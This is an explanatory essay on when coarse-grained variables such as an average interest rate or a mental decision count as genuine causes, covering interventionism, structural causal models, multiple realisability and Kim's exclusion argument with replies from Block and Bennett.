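# When a Coarse-Grained Cause Counts as a Real Cause: Causal Abstraction and Higher-Level Explanation

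## Coarse-grained variables, interventions and the question

Many causal claims, in science and in ordinary talk, leave out most of the detail of what happened. In "The rise in interest rates cut house-building", for example, the interest rate is a single number that stands for many separate loan offers. A variable is coarse-grained when it groups many distinct detailed states under one value. Temperature, a country's inflation rate and a person's intention to raise an arm are other examples. Philosophers of science and the statisticians and computer scientists who build causal models disagree about when such a variable is a genuine cause and whether it can ever explain an outcome better than the detailed states can.

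The claim about interest rates was in the American news in late 2026. The average rate on a thirty-year fixed mortgage was 7.11 percent on November 12, up from 6.24 percent a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. housing starts rise in October, but homes remain expensive* (2026). Confidence among home builders fell that month to its lowest level since April 2012. In the National Association of Home Builders press release *Builder Sentiment Continues to Fall on Affordability Concerns* (2026), the association's chief economist listed mortgage rates above 7 percent among the things holding buyers back. Battistini, Delle Chiaie and Gareis (2023), in *Monetary policy and housing investment in the euro area*, estimated that an unexpected rise of one percentage point in short-term rates lowers housing investment by around 5 percent in the euro area and 8 percent in the United States after about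 three years.

Yet the number of new houses is the sum of individual decisions. A couple sees the monthly payment on a quote and keeps renting, or a builder with unsold houses leaves a plot empty. These decisions depend on physical events in brains and computers, and if those events determine the decisions, they also determine the number of houses. It is then unclear what the interest rate contributes. When the coarse cause is mental and the fine one neural, this worry becomes the exclusion argument, which concludes that a sufficient physical cause leaves no role for a distinct higher-level cause. By contrast, Hoover (2006), in *Microfoundations and the Ontology of Macroeconomics*, holds that economic aggregates arise from individuals but still have causal relations of their own, in which the individuals' intentions are at most background.

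### An average and the rates beneath it

In a town with two mortgage lenders, North charges *n* percent, South charges *s* percent, and they lend equal amounts. The town's average rate, *R* = (*n* + *s*)/2, is the coarse-grained variable, and the pair (*n*, *s*) is the fine-grained variable, which records the detail. If the average is 6 percent, the pair might be (6, 6), (5, 7) or (7, 5). The pair the town has on a given day is the realiser of that day's average, meaning the particular detailed state that the average consists in.

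The average also supervenes on the pair, which means that the average cannot differ unless the pair differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the general slogan as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the town, the pair does not supervene on the average, since the pair can change from (6, 6) to (5, 7) while the average stays the same. The strength of "cannot" varies from case to case. Arithmetic rules out two towns with the same pair and different averages, whereas a law of nature prevents the electrical and thermal conductivity of metals from varying independently.

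Whether a property supervenes on a base depends on what the base includes. Suppose a forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas. But the copy is worth less at auction, and El Greco did not paint it, so value and authorship depend on things outside the canvas.

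Economists and philosophers still dispute whether microeconomic facts about individual decisions determine all macroeconomic facts. *Why Macroeconomics does not Supervene on Microeconomics* argues that they do not, rejecting an assumption that reductionists and their opponents had shared. Even if it is right, the puzzle about interest rates would still arise for any wider set of detailed facts that does determine the outcome.

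Supervenience is also a weaker relation than "settles" suggests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as a pattern in which properties vary together. Early critics worried that such a pattern may only be a sign that one thing determines another, whereas the puzzle depends on one thing actually determining another.

### Interventions

Two things can move together without one causing the other, and one can affect the other even when they don't move together. Xinhua reported that in October 2026, when mortgage rates were high, American builders started single-family houses at an annual rate of 864,000, up 4 percent on the month. That rise does not show that high rates had no effect on building. Builders' gloom in November does not show that rates were the cause either, because NAHB also pointed to tariffs on building materials, a shortage of workers and the price of fuel.

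Interventionism, a view developed most by the philosopher James Woodward, deals with this by asking what would happen if something changed the interest rate and nothing else that matters. Such a change is called an intervention. It reaches the effect only through the variable in question and is not correlated with the effect's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention. In these conditions, *I* is what changes *X*, and the question is whether *X* causes *Y*.

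*I* must take over *X* completely, so that the usual causes of *X* no longer affect it. *I* must not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. A doctor who hands out a useless pill violates this condition if patients get better through the placebo effect. *I* must not come from something that affects *Y* by another route. If someone sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure, the needle's position will correlate with storms because the pressure affects both. *I* must also leave the remaining causes of *Y* as they were.

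By this standard, a war is a bad intervention on mortgage rates. Xinhua attributed the 2026 rise to the American war against Iran, but a war can also raise the price of fuel, which builders have to buy. The central bank's ordinary decisions are not much better, because a bank raises rates when the economy is strong, and a strong economy also increases house sales. Battistini and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected changes in policy rates, which the state of the economy does not already explain. To isolate these changes, they had to assume that a policy surprise moves short-term rates at once but affects spending and prices only a quarter later, so their figures of 5 and 8 percent depend on that assumption. Gareis (2026), in *The fundamental drivers of recent developments in euro area housing investment*, used a similar model to separate the drag of the 2022–23 rate rises from weak overall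 demand and high construction costs. He found that the drag from interest rates peaked only in the second quarter of 2024.

An intervention can be a natural process with the right causal history, so the account can cover causes that nobody could ever manipulate. The account is circular in one respect, because all four conditions use causal terms and so cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. However, they do not presuppose an answer to whether *X* causes *Y*. An experimenter needs to know something about *I* and the other causes of *Y*, and can then learn from the result whether *X* causes *Y*.

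### The minimal condition

With interventions in hand, a definition of causation is short. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives it as follows, where *B* stands for the background circumstances:

*X* causes *Y* in *B* if and only if some intervention that changed the value of *X* in *B* would also change the value of *Y*.

Loosely, *X* is a cause of *Y* if changing *X* in at least one way would change *Y* or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of *Y*'s values. Woodward calls this condition minimal because a claim can meet it and still be a poor explanation. A single pair of values of *X* is enough, so *X* can meet the condition even if most changes to it would not affect *Y*.

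The clause about circumstances matters, as recent American housing data show. When the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, housing starts fell steadily until the end of the year. In the first half of 2023 mortgage rates remained high, but starts levelled off and stayed fairly high. The Chicago Fed's *Why Housing Has Been So Strong, but Might Not Be for Long* (2023) traces the change to old mortgages. In May 2023, 71 percent of fixed-rate mortgages carried a rate at least two points below the market rate, compared with roughly 1.5 percent at the peaks of earlier rounds of tightening. Owners with cheap loans would not sell, so first-time buyers, who normally make about 40 percent of purchases, turned to new houses. If that account is right, a rise in rates affects house-building partly through how many owners it discourages from selling, and the size and even the direction of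 the effect can depend on what loans people already hold. "Interest rates cut house-building" is therefore shorthand for a claim about some range of circumstances. Philosophers call the width of that range the stability of the relation.

### Two equations and an operator

Structural causal models make this kind of reasoning exact. A structural causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others. Each equation describes a separate mechanism that one could disturb without changing the others. In a toy model of a national housing market, *D* is the strength of demand in the economy, which is set outside the model and is equally likely to be 0 (weak) or 2 (strong). *R* is the interest rate in percent, and *H* is the number of houses, in thousands, that builders start in a year.

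*R* = 4 + *D*

*H* = 100 − 10*R* + 15*D*

The first equation describes the central bank's habit of raising interest rates when demand is strong. In the second, each extra percentage point on the interest rate reduces the number of houses by ten thousand, and strong demand increases it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(*R* = 6) for setting *R* to 6 by an intervention. The operation deletes the equation for *R*, writes *R* = 6 in its place, and leaves every other equation alone. *R* no longer listens to *D*, while *H* still depends on both. The results are these, in thousands of houses:

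| | Weak demand (*D* = 0) | Strong demand (*D* = 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 (*R* = 4) | 70 (*R* = 6) | 65 |
| do(*R* = 4) | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| do(*R* = 6) | 40 | 70 | 55 |

In this economy, setting the rate at 6 instead of 4 lowers building by 20, whatever the level of demand. Someone who only observes the economy may conclude that high rates do not harm builders, because building is higher in the years when rates are high, 70 against 60. In symbols, the expected value of *H* given an observed *R* = 6 is 70, while the expected value of *H* given do(*R* = 6) is 55. These differ because an observed rate of 6 percent is evidence of strong demand, and an imposed one is not.

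When *R* is coarse-grained, though, "set *R* to 6" is an incomplete instruction, because many pairs of rates in the town with two lenders average 6. Raising the average also requires raising at least one lender's rate. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues more generally that an intervention on a coarse variable changes its realiser at the same time. He rejects the demand that it leave the realiser unchanged, since this would make every such variable causally inert by definition.

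### Three questions

Arguments about coarse-grained causes often run together three questions:

1. Does changing the coarse variable change the effect?
2. Does the effect depend on how the coarse variable is realised?
3. Does the coarse description explain the effect better than the fine one, or only as well?

Two versions of the town show how the answers can differ. In both, North and South are initially at (5, 5) and builders start 50 houses a year. In Eastfield, buyers of new houses borrow from both lenders equally, and *H* = 100 − 5*n* − 5*s*. In Westfield, South lends only on old houses, and *H* = 100 − 10*n*. Raising the average from 5 to 6 reduces the number of new houses in Eastfield to 40, whether the new pair is (6, 6), (7, 5) or (5, 7). In Westfield, the number falls to 40 with (6, 6) and to 30 with (7, 5), but stays at 50 with (5, 7).

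In both towns, at least some ways of changing the average change house-building, so the average passes Woodward's minimal condition. But setting the average is a well-defined macro intervention only in Eastfield, where the effect is the same whichever realiser brings the average about. Woodward calls the underlying fact conditional irrelevance, meaning that once the average is given, further changes in the pair make no difference to the effect. Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realisability, which requires only that the average have several possible realisers and holds in Westfield too.

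Woodward considers a stricter definition of causation, on which *X* causes *Y* only if, for some pair of values, *all* interventions that change *X* from one to the other change *Y* in the same way. Under this definition, the average rate does not cause house-building in Westfield. One reason to accept the stricter definition is that "what would happen if the average rose to 6?" has no single answer there. However, it is very demanding and appears to make false many causal claims that people ordinarily accept. Woodward thinks neither definition is more correct, and mostly uses the weaker one.

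Even in Eastfield, whether the coarse description explains better is a separate question. A resident who asks why builders started only 40 houses can be told that the average rate was 6 percent, or that North charged 5 percent and South charged 7. Woodward claims only that the coarse answer is no worse than the fine one. The philosopher Brad Weslake argues that higher-level explanations can be superior, even for someone with a complete physics and no limits on calculation. According to Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, the claim that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level has become close to orthodoxy, though its defenders give different reasons, including that higher-level explanations are deeper, more abstract or easier to compute with. Robertson and Wilson add that explanations at different levels need not compete. A lightning strike and a discarded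 match are rival explanations of a bushfire, but the lightning strike and a changing climate can both be right.

Much also depends on which fine-grained explanation the coarse one is compared with. Perhaps the movements of the stock market follow in principle from particle physics, but nobody can write the derivation down. Woodward holds that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, so he does not count a derivation that exists only in principle, whereas those who ask what an ideal physicist could explain do count it.

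The same three questions apply to every case below, from a peg that does not fit through a hole to a neural network, and their answers do not always agree.

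## A peg, a board and money: one cause with many physical forms

A wooden board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this example in a 1975 essay to argue that a coarse description can explain what a fine one cannot. His explanation needs only rigidity and geometry. The peg and the board keep their shape, the peg is narrower than the square hole, and its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole.

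A physicist with unlimited time could reach the same result from the particles that make up the peg and the board. Putnam held that people who can deduce what a system does from its particles may still be unable to explain it from them, a principle that Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* quotes and disputes. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) reports that if somebody insisted on calling the particle account an explanation, Putnam was content to call it a "terrible" one. His reason was generality. The geometric explanation also covers steel, plastic and any other rigid pegs of that size, while the particle account covers only one peg, because no other will ever have exactly the same molecular structure.

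The peg's size and rigidity are coarse-grained properties, and the arrangement of its particles is their realiser. Many arrangements would give the peg the same size and rigidity, so these properties are multiply realisable. Putnam was mainly interested in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the idea with pain, which might consist in brain states in mammals, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer and states of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

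### Money and Gresham's law

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used multiple realisability to argue against the view that the laws of the special sciences reduce to laws of physics, as many philosophers expected. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics, psychology and geology. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a simple example of reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles up when they mix it with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' law from chemistry. Philosophers call such connecting statements bridge laws. They are easy to find here because each thing the cook mentions has a single chemical counterpart.

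Fodor's counterexample was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If a worn silver coin and a full-weight one both buy a shilling's worth of goods, people spend the worn coin and keep the heavy one. Any true generalisation in economics would have served, so Fodor's argument does not require Gresham's law to be true. It relies only on the law being about monetary exchanges, which people have made with wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if that list matched a kind that physicists use. A bridge law linking monetary exchanges to a physical kind would also have to cover exchanges in moneys that nobody has invented yet.

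Fodor accepted that every event economists discuss is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. He rejected the stronger claim that every *kind* of event in economics corresponds to a kind in physics. If that claim were true, special sciences such as economics and psychology would exist only because particles are too small to see and brains are hidden inside skulls. Fodor thought that economists and psychologists would need their own vocabulary even if they could see everything, because some things that belong to different physical kinds behave alike.

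### Two conclusions

Fodor's argument runs as follows:

1. A law in a special science connects kinds of event, such as certain monetary exchanges and what people do with their coins afterwards.
2. Events of one such kind have physically unlike realisers.
3. So the only physical description that matches the kind is a list of its realisers with "or" between them.
4. Such a list does not pick out a kind in physics, and a statement that contains it is not a law.
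5. Reducing the special-science law to physics requires a bridge law from its kinds to physical kinds.
6. Therefore the special-science law does not reduce to physics.

This is a conclusion about reduction. Putnam's conclusion that the coarse explanation is *better* needs a further premise, for instance that an explanation improves as it covers more cases.

One can accept either conclusion without the other. Fodor thought that scientists could work out, for each realiser, the physical mechanism by which events obey an economic or psychological law. A law can therefore resist reduction even if physics explains each event that falls under it. Putnam remarked in a footnote that identifying mental states with physical ones would have no explanatory value even if only ordinary protoplasm could support a human psychology. Taken literally, that remark makes his claim about explanation independent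 of multiple realisability. The peg is also a poor example for the argument about reduction, because length and rigidity are already physical properties.

The argument about reduction depends mostly on step 4. Fodor defended it with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat, but he denied that "sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat" is a law. He also admitted that he could define "kind" only through "law" and knew no way out of the circle.

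Sober doubts that containing an "or" stops a statement from being a law. The law that water at a given pressure boils above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, which is also a list. A defender of Fodor can reply that all these temperatures produce boiling by the same process, whereas the realisers of a special-science kind work in different ways. Sober grants the difference but does not see why it prevents a list from appearing in a law. He adds that the special-science law follows logically from the separate physical laws and the lists of realisers. This derivation seems to him to explain the law, whether or not every line in it is a law.

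### Jade

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought Fodor was right about lists but had missed what followed. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) points out that jade is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore lacks a feature philosophers expect of a law, which is that each positive case gives a reason to expect the same of the next.

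Kim supports this with a general argument. For example, if black ravens supported "everything that is a raven or a swan is black", they would also support its consequence that all swans are black, and nobody would have to look at a swan. He objects only to descriptions that group causally unlike things together. "Emeralds are green" is a respectable law even though every emerald is either African or non-African, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

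Kim then applies this to pain. Even if experiments on people firmly established that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, they would give no reason to expect the same in Martians who have pains but a quite different physical make-up, because the result depends on how human brains work. Pain and the list of its realisers apply to exactly the same creatures, so Fodor cannot easily declare the list unfit for laws and keep pain as a scientific kind. Kim concludes that psychology may split into separate theories for separate physical structures, as the theory of jade splits into a theory of jadeite and a theory of nephrite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes this as standing the antireductionist argument on its head. Others resisted, including McClamrock, who denies in *Emergence Unscathed* that multiple realisability disqualifies psychological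 kinds from science.

In his second paper with the main title *Special sciences*, Fodor (1997) replied to Kim with an argument from induction, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In Clarke's reconstruction, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, good inductions rest on laws, so a law must be as broad as the inferences the evidence warrants. If observed pains warrant a conclusion about pains in general, the law concerns pain, and separate laws for people and Martians would leave out part of what the evidence supports.

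According to Sober, Fodor also argued that scientists should accept the strongest claim compatible with their evidence. "These physical states are all cases of pain, and pain causes anxiety" is stronger than "these physical states all cause anxiety". Sober replies that the two claims are compatible, and that a reductionist could accept the stronger one and still explain it in lower-level terms. Fodor had no account of why such broad regularities exist. Loewer (2009) took Fodor's own question as the title of his criticism of Fodor's view, *Why is there Anything Except Physics*. In a 1998 review that Loewer quotes, Fodor acknowledged that his picture of the sciences might be wrong, or that it might be "too soon to tell".

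The disagreement between Kim and Fodor depends partly on which realisers the evidence covers. In Kim's jade example, the millions of green samples were all jadeite. Had they included plenty of nephrite, "jade is green" would be well supported despite the chemical difference. Economists can likewise check Gresham's law against both coins and paper. Different moneys plausibly behave alike because people respond to what a money will buy. But if one money rotted, its holders would hurry to spend it whatever it was worth, and Gresham's law could fail for that money. Kim's warning therefore holds for untested realisers that may work differently, but it does not show that physically unlike realisers must have unlike effects.

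### Too much detail, or no explanation

Sober objects to Putnam that an explanation with more detail than it needs is still an explanation. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fits the square hole because it is green, since its colour has no influence on the outcome. The particle account contains no such mistake, because the particles do determine what the peg does.

The peg's colour and its particles can look alike because, with its dimensions fixed, the peg would still have gone through only one hole if either had been different. A fair test of particles against dimensions would also have to change the dimensions while fixing the particles, which is impossible because the dimensions supervene on the particles. Sober concludes that this way of testing for causes cannot favour the dimensions over their realisers. Woodward rejects the same impossible demand in his account of interventions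 on coarse variables.

The choice between geometric and particle explanations is a choice between breadth and depth. If two peg-and-board systems are made of different materials, one geometric explanation covers both, but each needs its own particle explanation. Putnam considered the single explanation objectively better. Sober thinks the particle explanations also show how different systems arrive at the same result, and that the choice is a matter of taste. He agrees that unity can be a reason to believe one theory over another, but here both explanations are true.

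### Smoking and its ingredients

Sober supports this with the example of smoking and lung cancer. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, finding out which one a patient inhaled still helps to explain the cancer. Ross (2020) replies in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* that Sober has chosen the wrong thing to explain. A single patient's cancer has only one realiser, so multiple realisability appears only when researchers ask why lung cancer occurs across a population. For that question, the choice of level is not a matter of taste.

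An invented town of 1,000 people, 500 of them smokers, illustrates her point. Half of the smokers inhale ingredient A and the other half inhale ingredient B. Either ingredient always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Removing A from cigarettes prevents 250 cases, while ending smoking prevents all 500. Statistically, smoking explains all the variation in who gets cancer, while the presence of A explains one third. Ross says smoking has causal control of broader scope. It also better meets the requirement of proportionality, that a cause be described with neither too much nor too little detail.

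She rejects the suggestion that "A or B" would explain the cancers equally well. Her reasons are that medical researchers seldom explain a disease by listing every cause, that it is unclear what intervening on an "or" would mean, and that the list does not explain why different causes have the same effect. These are good objections to treating "A or B" as a cause, but a fine-grained variable need not take that form. A variable that records what each resident inhales (nothing, A or B) also explains all the variation, and an experimenter could set it. So in this town, smoking explains more than ingredient A does, but only as much as the full fine-grained variable.

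The balance shifts if the ingredients differ in strength. Suppose that A causes cancer in 30 percent of those who inhale it and B in 10 percent. Sober shows that the probability of cancer given smoking is then an average of the two, weighted by how common each ingredient is among smokers:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A) × Pr(A | smoking) + Pr(cancer | B) × Pr(B | smoking)

With equal shares this comes to 20 percent. If every manufacturer switches to A, the figure rises to 30 percent, although nobody has started or stopped smoking. Smoking is still a cause in Woodward's minimal sense, but the fine-grained variable now predicts more, and a manufacturer can use it to identify what to remove.

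Ross thinks the right level of explanation depends on where the causes converge, and that it is not always the higher level. Somewhere between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. Unlike the carcinogens that realise smoking, these mutations have no evident coarse variable that they all realise. They do all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, which explains the disease across patients at a level between genes and symptoms. Her account therefore supports neither Fodor's view that the special sciences are independent nor reduction in every case.

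### Four meanings of "abstract"

Part of the dispute between Putnam and Sober comes from the word "general". Clarke separates four ways in which one explanation can be more abstract than another, using the example of people and monkeys who hallucinate after taking the drug mescaline. Each way has a counterpart in the peg example.

| What makes the explanation more abstract | Mescaline | Peg |
|---|---|---|
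| Its generalisation covers more individuals | All mammals instead of only humans | Steel and plastic pegs as well as wooden ones |
| Its generalisation covers more values of the cause | Every dose instead of a few narrow ranges | Every width of peg instead of one |
| It states the cause less specifically | "Over 1,000 mg" instead of "exactly 2,500 mg" | "Between 0.71 and 1 inch wide" instead of "15/16 of an inch" |
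| It is easier to take in | A plain number instead of an equivalent formula | A few lengths instead of a list of particles |

For each kind, Clarke asks whether the abstractness improves understanding of the particular case or only makes the explanation useful elsewhere. A generalisation about all mammals helps with a monkey called Mojo. Whether it also improves understanding of why a woman called Eve hallucinated depends on disputed ideas, such as the view that explaining means unifying. A generalisation that covers every dose does help with Eve, because it shows what would have happened if she had taken less. Simplicity helps ordinary people but would add nothing for a being who could follow any calculation instantly.

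The geometric account's application to other pegs, which Putnam praises, therefore need not make it a better explanation of this one. The stronger point in its favour is that it implies what would have happened to this peg at other widths. At 0.7 inches, for instance, it would have passed through both holes. A particle account that included the laws of motion would imply the same, but in a form that nobody could use. Clarke is also inclined to deny that the strength of the evidence for a generalisation affects how well it explains. If he is right, Fodor's argument from induction may support broad laws without showing that they explain better.

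A higher-level explanation is not always more abstract in all four ways. Clarke compares two epidemiologists who explain why over a million people carried herpes in 1990. One traces a million chains of infection. The other uses an equation based on the society's network of sexual relationships and its attitude to condoms. The second explanation is easier to take in and mentions 900,000 earlier carriers without naming them. But its generalisation covers neither more individuals, since it concerns populations instead of persons, nor more values of the same causes.

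Multiple realisability is common. Fodor mentions the property of being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which a tourist, a crate of oranges and a stray dog can all have, and no science has a law about it. Even a useful coarse variable may suit one effect and not another. An oak peg and a steel peg of the same size both stop at the round hole, but the oak one floats and the steel one sinks. Size and rigidity settle whether a peg passes through the hole because, once they are fixed, their realisers make no further difference to that effect. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Size and rigidity don't settle whether the peg floats, although they have just as many realisers.

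## A decision and its neurons: the exclusion argument

Putnam and Sober disagreed about how well a peg's particles explain its behaviour, but neither doubted that the particles determine it. Neurons seem to determine human behaviour in the same way. Suppose that Ruth decides to vote for a motion and raises her arm. Many different patterns of firing in her brain could have realised the same decision. The actual pattern sent signals down her spinal cord that made her shoulder muscles contract, and her arm went up. A physiologist could describe all of this without mentioning a decision.

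Kim argued that if a decision is distinct from the neural activity that realises it, there is nothing left for the decision to cause. He was arguing against non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical but that mental properties are not identical with physical ones. Fodor held a view of this kind.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

The philosopher Karen Bennett presents the problem as a set of five claims, in *Exclusion Again* (Bennett, 2007). Applied to Ruth, they are as follows:

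1. Distinctness: Ruth's decision is not identical with its neural realiser.
2. Completeness: every physical event, including the rise of her arm, has a sufficient physical cause.
3. No systematic overdetermination: movements that follow decisions do not regularly have two independent causes, each enough by itself, as a death does when two bullets from a firing squad strike at once.
4. Efficacy: Ruth's decision causes her arm to rise.
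5. Exclusion: an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.

Completeness implies that a physical event, presumably the firing in Ruth's brain, is enough to make her arm rise. Efficacy implies that her decision causes the rise too. If the decision and the firing are distinct, the movement has two causes, and exclusion implies that it is overdetermined. This contradicts the third claim, so at least one of the five claims must be false. Giving up any one of them removes the contradiction.

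All five are hard to give up. Multiple realisability supports distinctness. Kim's *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) needs only a modest version of completeness, on which any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. This allows for physical events without causes, and even for immaterial souls, as long as they have no physical effects. Biology is not complete in this way, since radiation, a non-biological cause, makes cells mutate.

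Kim defended efficacy by arguing that if beliefs and intentions had no effects, nobody would act on a decision or reach a new belief by reasoning from old ones. Fodor thought that if mental causation were an illusion, "it's the end of the world" (quoted in Kertész 2019, *The chances of higher-level causation*). Kim saw no way to challenge exclusion and thought that every physicalist must accept completeness, so he concluded that physicalists who want decisions to have effects must give up distinctness.

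### Decisions that cause other mental states

Kim argues that Ruth's decision cannot affect even her other mental states, and he illustrates the argument with a square. Her decision, *M*, is at the top left, and *M*\*, the nervousness she feels a moment later on seeing that no other hands are up, is at the top right. The brain states that realise them, *P* and *P*\*, are below. The vertical sides stand for supervenience. An arrow along the bottom shows *P* causing *P*\*, and an arrow along the top shows *M* causing *M*\*, which is the claim under examination.

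Once *P*\* occurs, Ruth must be nervous, whatever happened before. Kim therefore asks how *M* could also be responsible for *M*\*, and the only answer he accepts is that *M* causes *M*\* by causing *P*\*. Similarly, people who want to get rid of a headache have to change the underlying brain state. The diagram now has a diagonal arrow from *M* down to *P*\*. But *P* is already sufficient for *P*\*, so exclusion requires us to reject one of the two causes. If we rejected *P*, completeness would still require a physical cause of *P*\* at the time of *M*, and we would have to restore *P*. We must therefore reject *M*, which leaves only the bottom arrow, from *P* to *P*\*.

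Kim accepts that nervousness may follow decisions like Ruth's reliably and as a matter of law. He compares the two states to successive shadows of a moving car, which follow one another without the first causing the second.

The argument moves between properties and events, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, who reconstruct it line by line in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, find that it needs an unstated premise. Distinctness concerns properties, such as being a decision and being a certain pattern of firing, whereas causes are events. Without a further premise, the other claims imply only that Ruth's decision and the firing are one event, which Fodor already accepted under the name of token physicalism. Kim needs the premise, which he had defended in 1976, that instances of different properties are different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that this premise rules out the usual form of non-reductive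 physicalism from the start. It also fits badly with exclusion. Killing and murdering are different properties, so the premise makes Brutus's killing of Caesar and his murder of Caesar two simultaneous events with many of the same effects, yet nobody would call those effects overdetermined.

Treating the decision and the firing as one event does not completely remove the worry. A singer can shatter a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The shriek is a single event, but it breaks the glass because of its pitch and loudness, not the meaning of the words. Ned Block takes this example from Fred Dretske in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003). We can similarly ask whether the event in Ruth's brain raises her arm because it is a decision or only because of its electrical properties. Kim hinted that his argument could be rebuilt along these lines, but according to Marras and Yli-Vakkuri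 he never did so explicitly.

### Markets, genes and the bottom of physics

The exclusion argument applies to more than minds. In Eastfield, the imaginary town with two lenders, rates of 5 and 7 percent are enough to bring house-building down to 40. By the exclusion argument, their average has no effect, even though any other pair of rates with that average would have had the same result. A gene has its effects through the molecules that compose it, and a law through what particular police officers and judges do. If exclusion holds in general, it rules out genes and laws as causes, just as it rules out Ruth's decision.

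The exclusion argument also applies to neurons. Neural properties supervene on biochemical ones, which supervene on atomic ones, which supervene on those of elementary particles. If causes at each level exclude those at the level above, all causal power drains down to the particles. Block adds that there may be no lowest level. In 2003 he regarded it as an open question in physics whether matter divides endlessly, with different properties at each level. If it does, and every level loses its causal power to the one below, nothing causes anything.

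Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using this reasoning in court. The lawyer argues that his client need not pay, because whether cancer ever causes death depends on whether physics has a bottom level, and physicists do not know if it does. Block assumes nobody would accept this defence. We know that some things cause others even though we do not know whether there is a bottom level, so Kim's argument must contain a mistake, which Block thinks is exclusion.

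Block rejects the reply that endless levels are only a sceptical fantasy, like the idea that the world began five seconds ago with false traces of a past. If there were no past, the evidence that cancer kills would be worthless, but it would still be perfectly good if matter were infinitely divisible, as educated people are said to have believed before the atomic theory.

Block discusses two answers that Kim gave to the draining problem in his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*. The first is that Ruth's decision, her neural properties and her atomic properties are all properties of Ruth, so no causal power passes from large things to small ones. Block replies that it would still pass from her mental properties to her physical ones. Kim's second answer is that if being water just is being H₂O, there is only one property, so the water cannot lose its causal power to the H₂O. Draining therefore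 stops wherever a property is identical with a particular arrangement of parts. Kim responds to Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), explaining that he designed the argument to draw out the consequences of one popular view of the mind.

The second answer works where there is an identity, but multiply realisable properties lack one. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, yet both are rigid, and the same laws of motion apply to both while they stay rigid. In such cases Kim usually splits the coarse property into one property for each kind of realiser, as he did with jade. Block replies that rigidity already appears in a causal law, so Kim needs to explain why the laws about particles should undercut it. The same applies to the average rate in Eastfield. Kim could split it into the average of 5 and 7 and the average of 6 and 6, but the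 two have exactly the same effect on house-building, so the split would gain nothing.

### Reducing the decision to its realiser

Kim did not conclude that decisions are powerless. He preferred to give up distinctness, and he described how a reduction would go:

1. Define the mental state by its typical causes and effects. To be in pain, for example, is to be in some state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes wincing and groaning.
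2. Find the physical state that fits this definition in a given population, such as human beings.
3. Identify each instance of the mental state with the instance of the physical state that fits the definition on that occasion.

Suppose a decision is a state that typically results from weighing reasons and typically leads to action. Ruth's decision is then the neural firing that played this role in her. Since the firing raised her arm, her decision did too, so it is a genuine cause. A general law about decisions may still be no more unified than "jade is green", which covers two different minerals.

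Kim thought that beliefs and intentions could probably be defined in this way, but that the felt quality of experience could not. For example, two people might differ in how red looks to them even though the states behind their experiences have the same causes and effects. His own argument therefore implies that how a pain feels has no effects. This is one reason even philosophers who accept reduction for decisions look for other replies.

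### Two causes without a firing squad

Bennett keeps both the decision and the neurons as causes and gives up exclusion. She argues that an effect can have two sufficient causes without being overdetermined in the way that a firing-squad death is, and she offers a test. For the decision and the firing to overdetermine the rise of Ruth's arm, both of these statements must be true, and not just because they describe something impossible:

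- If the decision had occurred without the firing, the arm would still have risen.
- If the firing had occurred without the decision, the arm would still have risen.

With two marksmen, the matching statements are both true, since either bullet would have killed alone. For Ruth, the second statement is either false or only trivially true. If "the firing" means just the activity of certain neurons, it could occur without a decision, for instance in neurons kept alive in a dish, but then no arm would rise, so the statement is false. If "the firing" includes everything in the brain and its surroundings that the movement requires, then on a physicalist view the decision has to be there too, so the statement is trivially true because it describes an impossible case.

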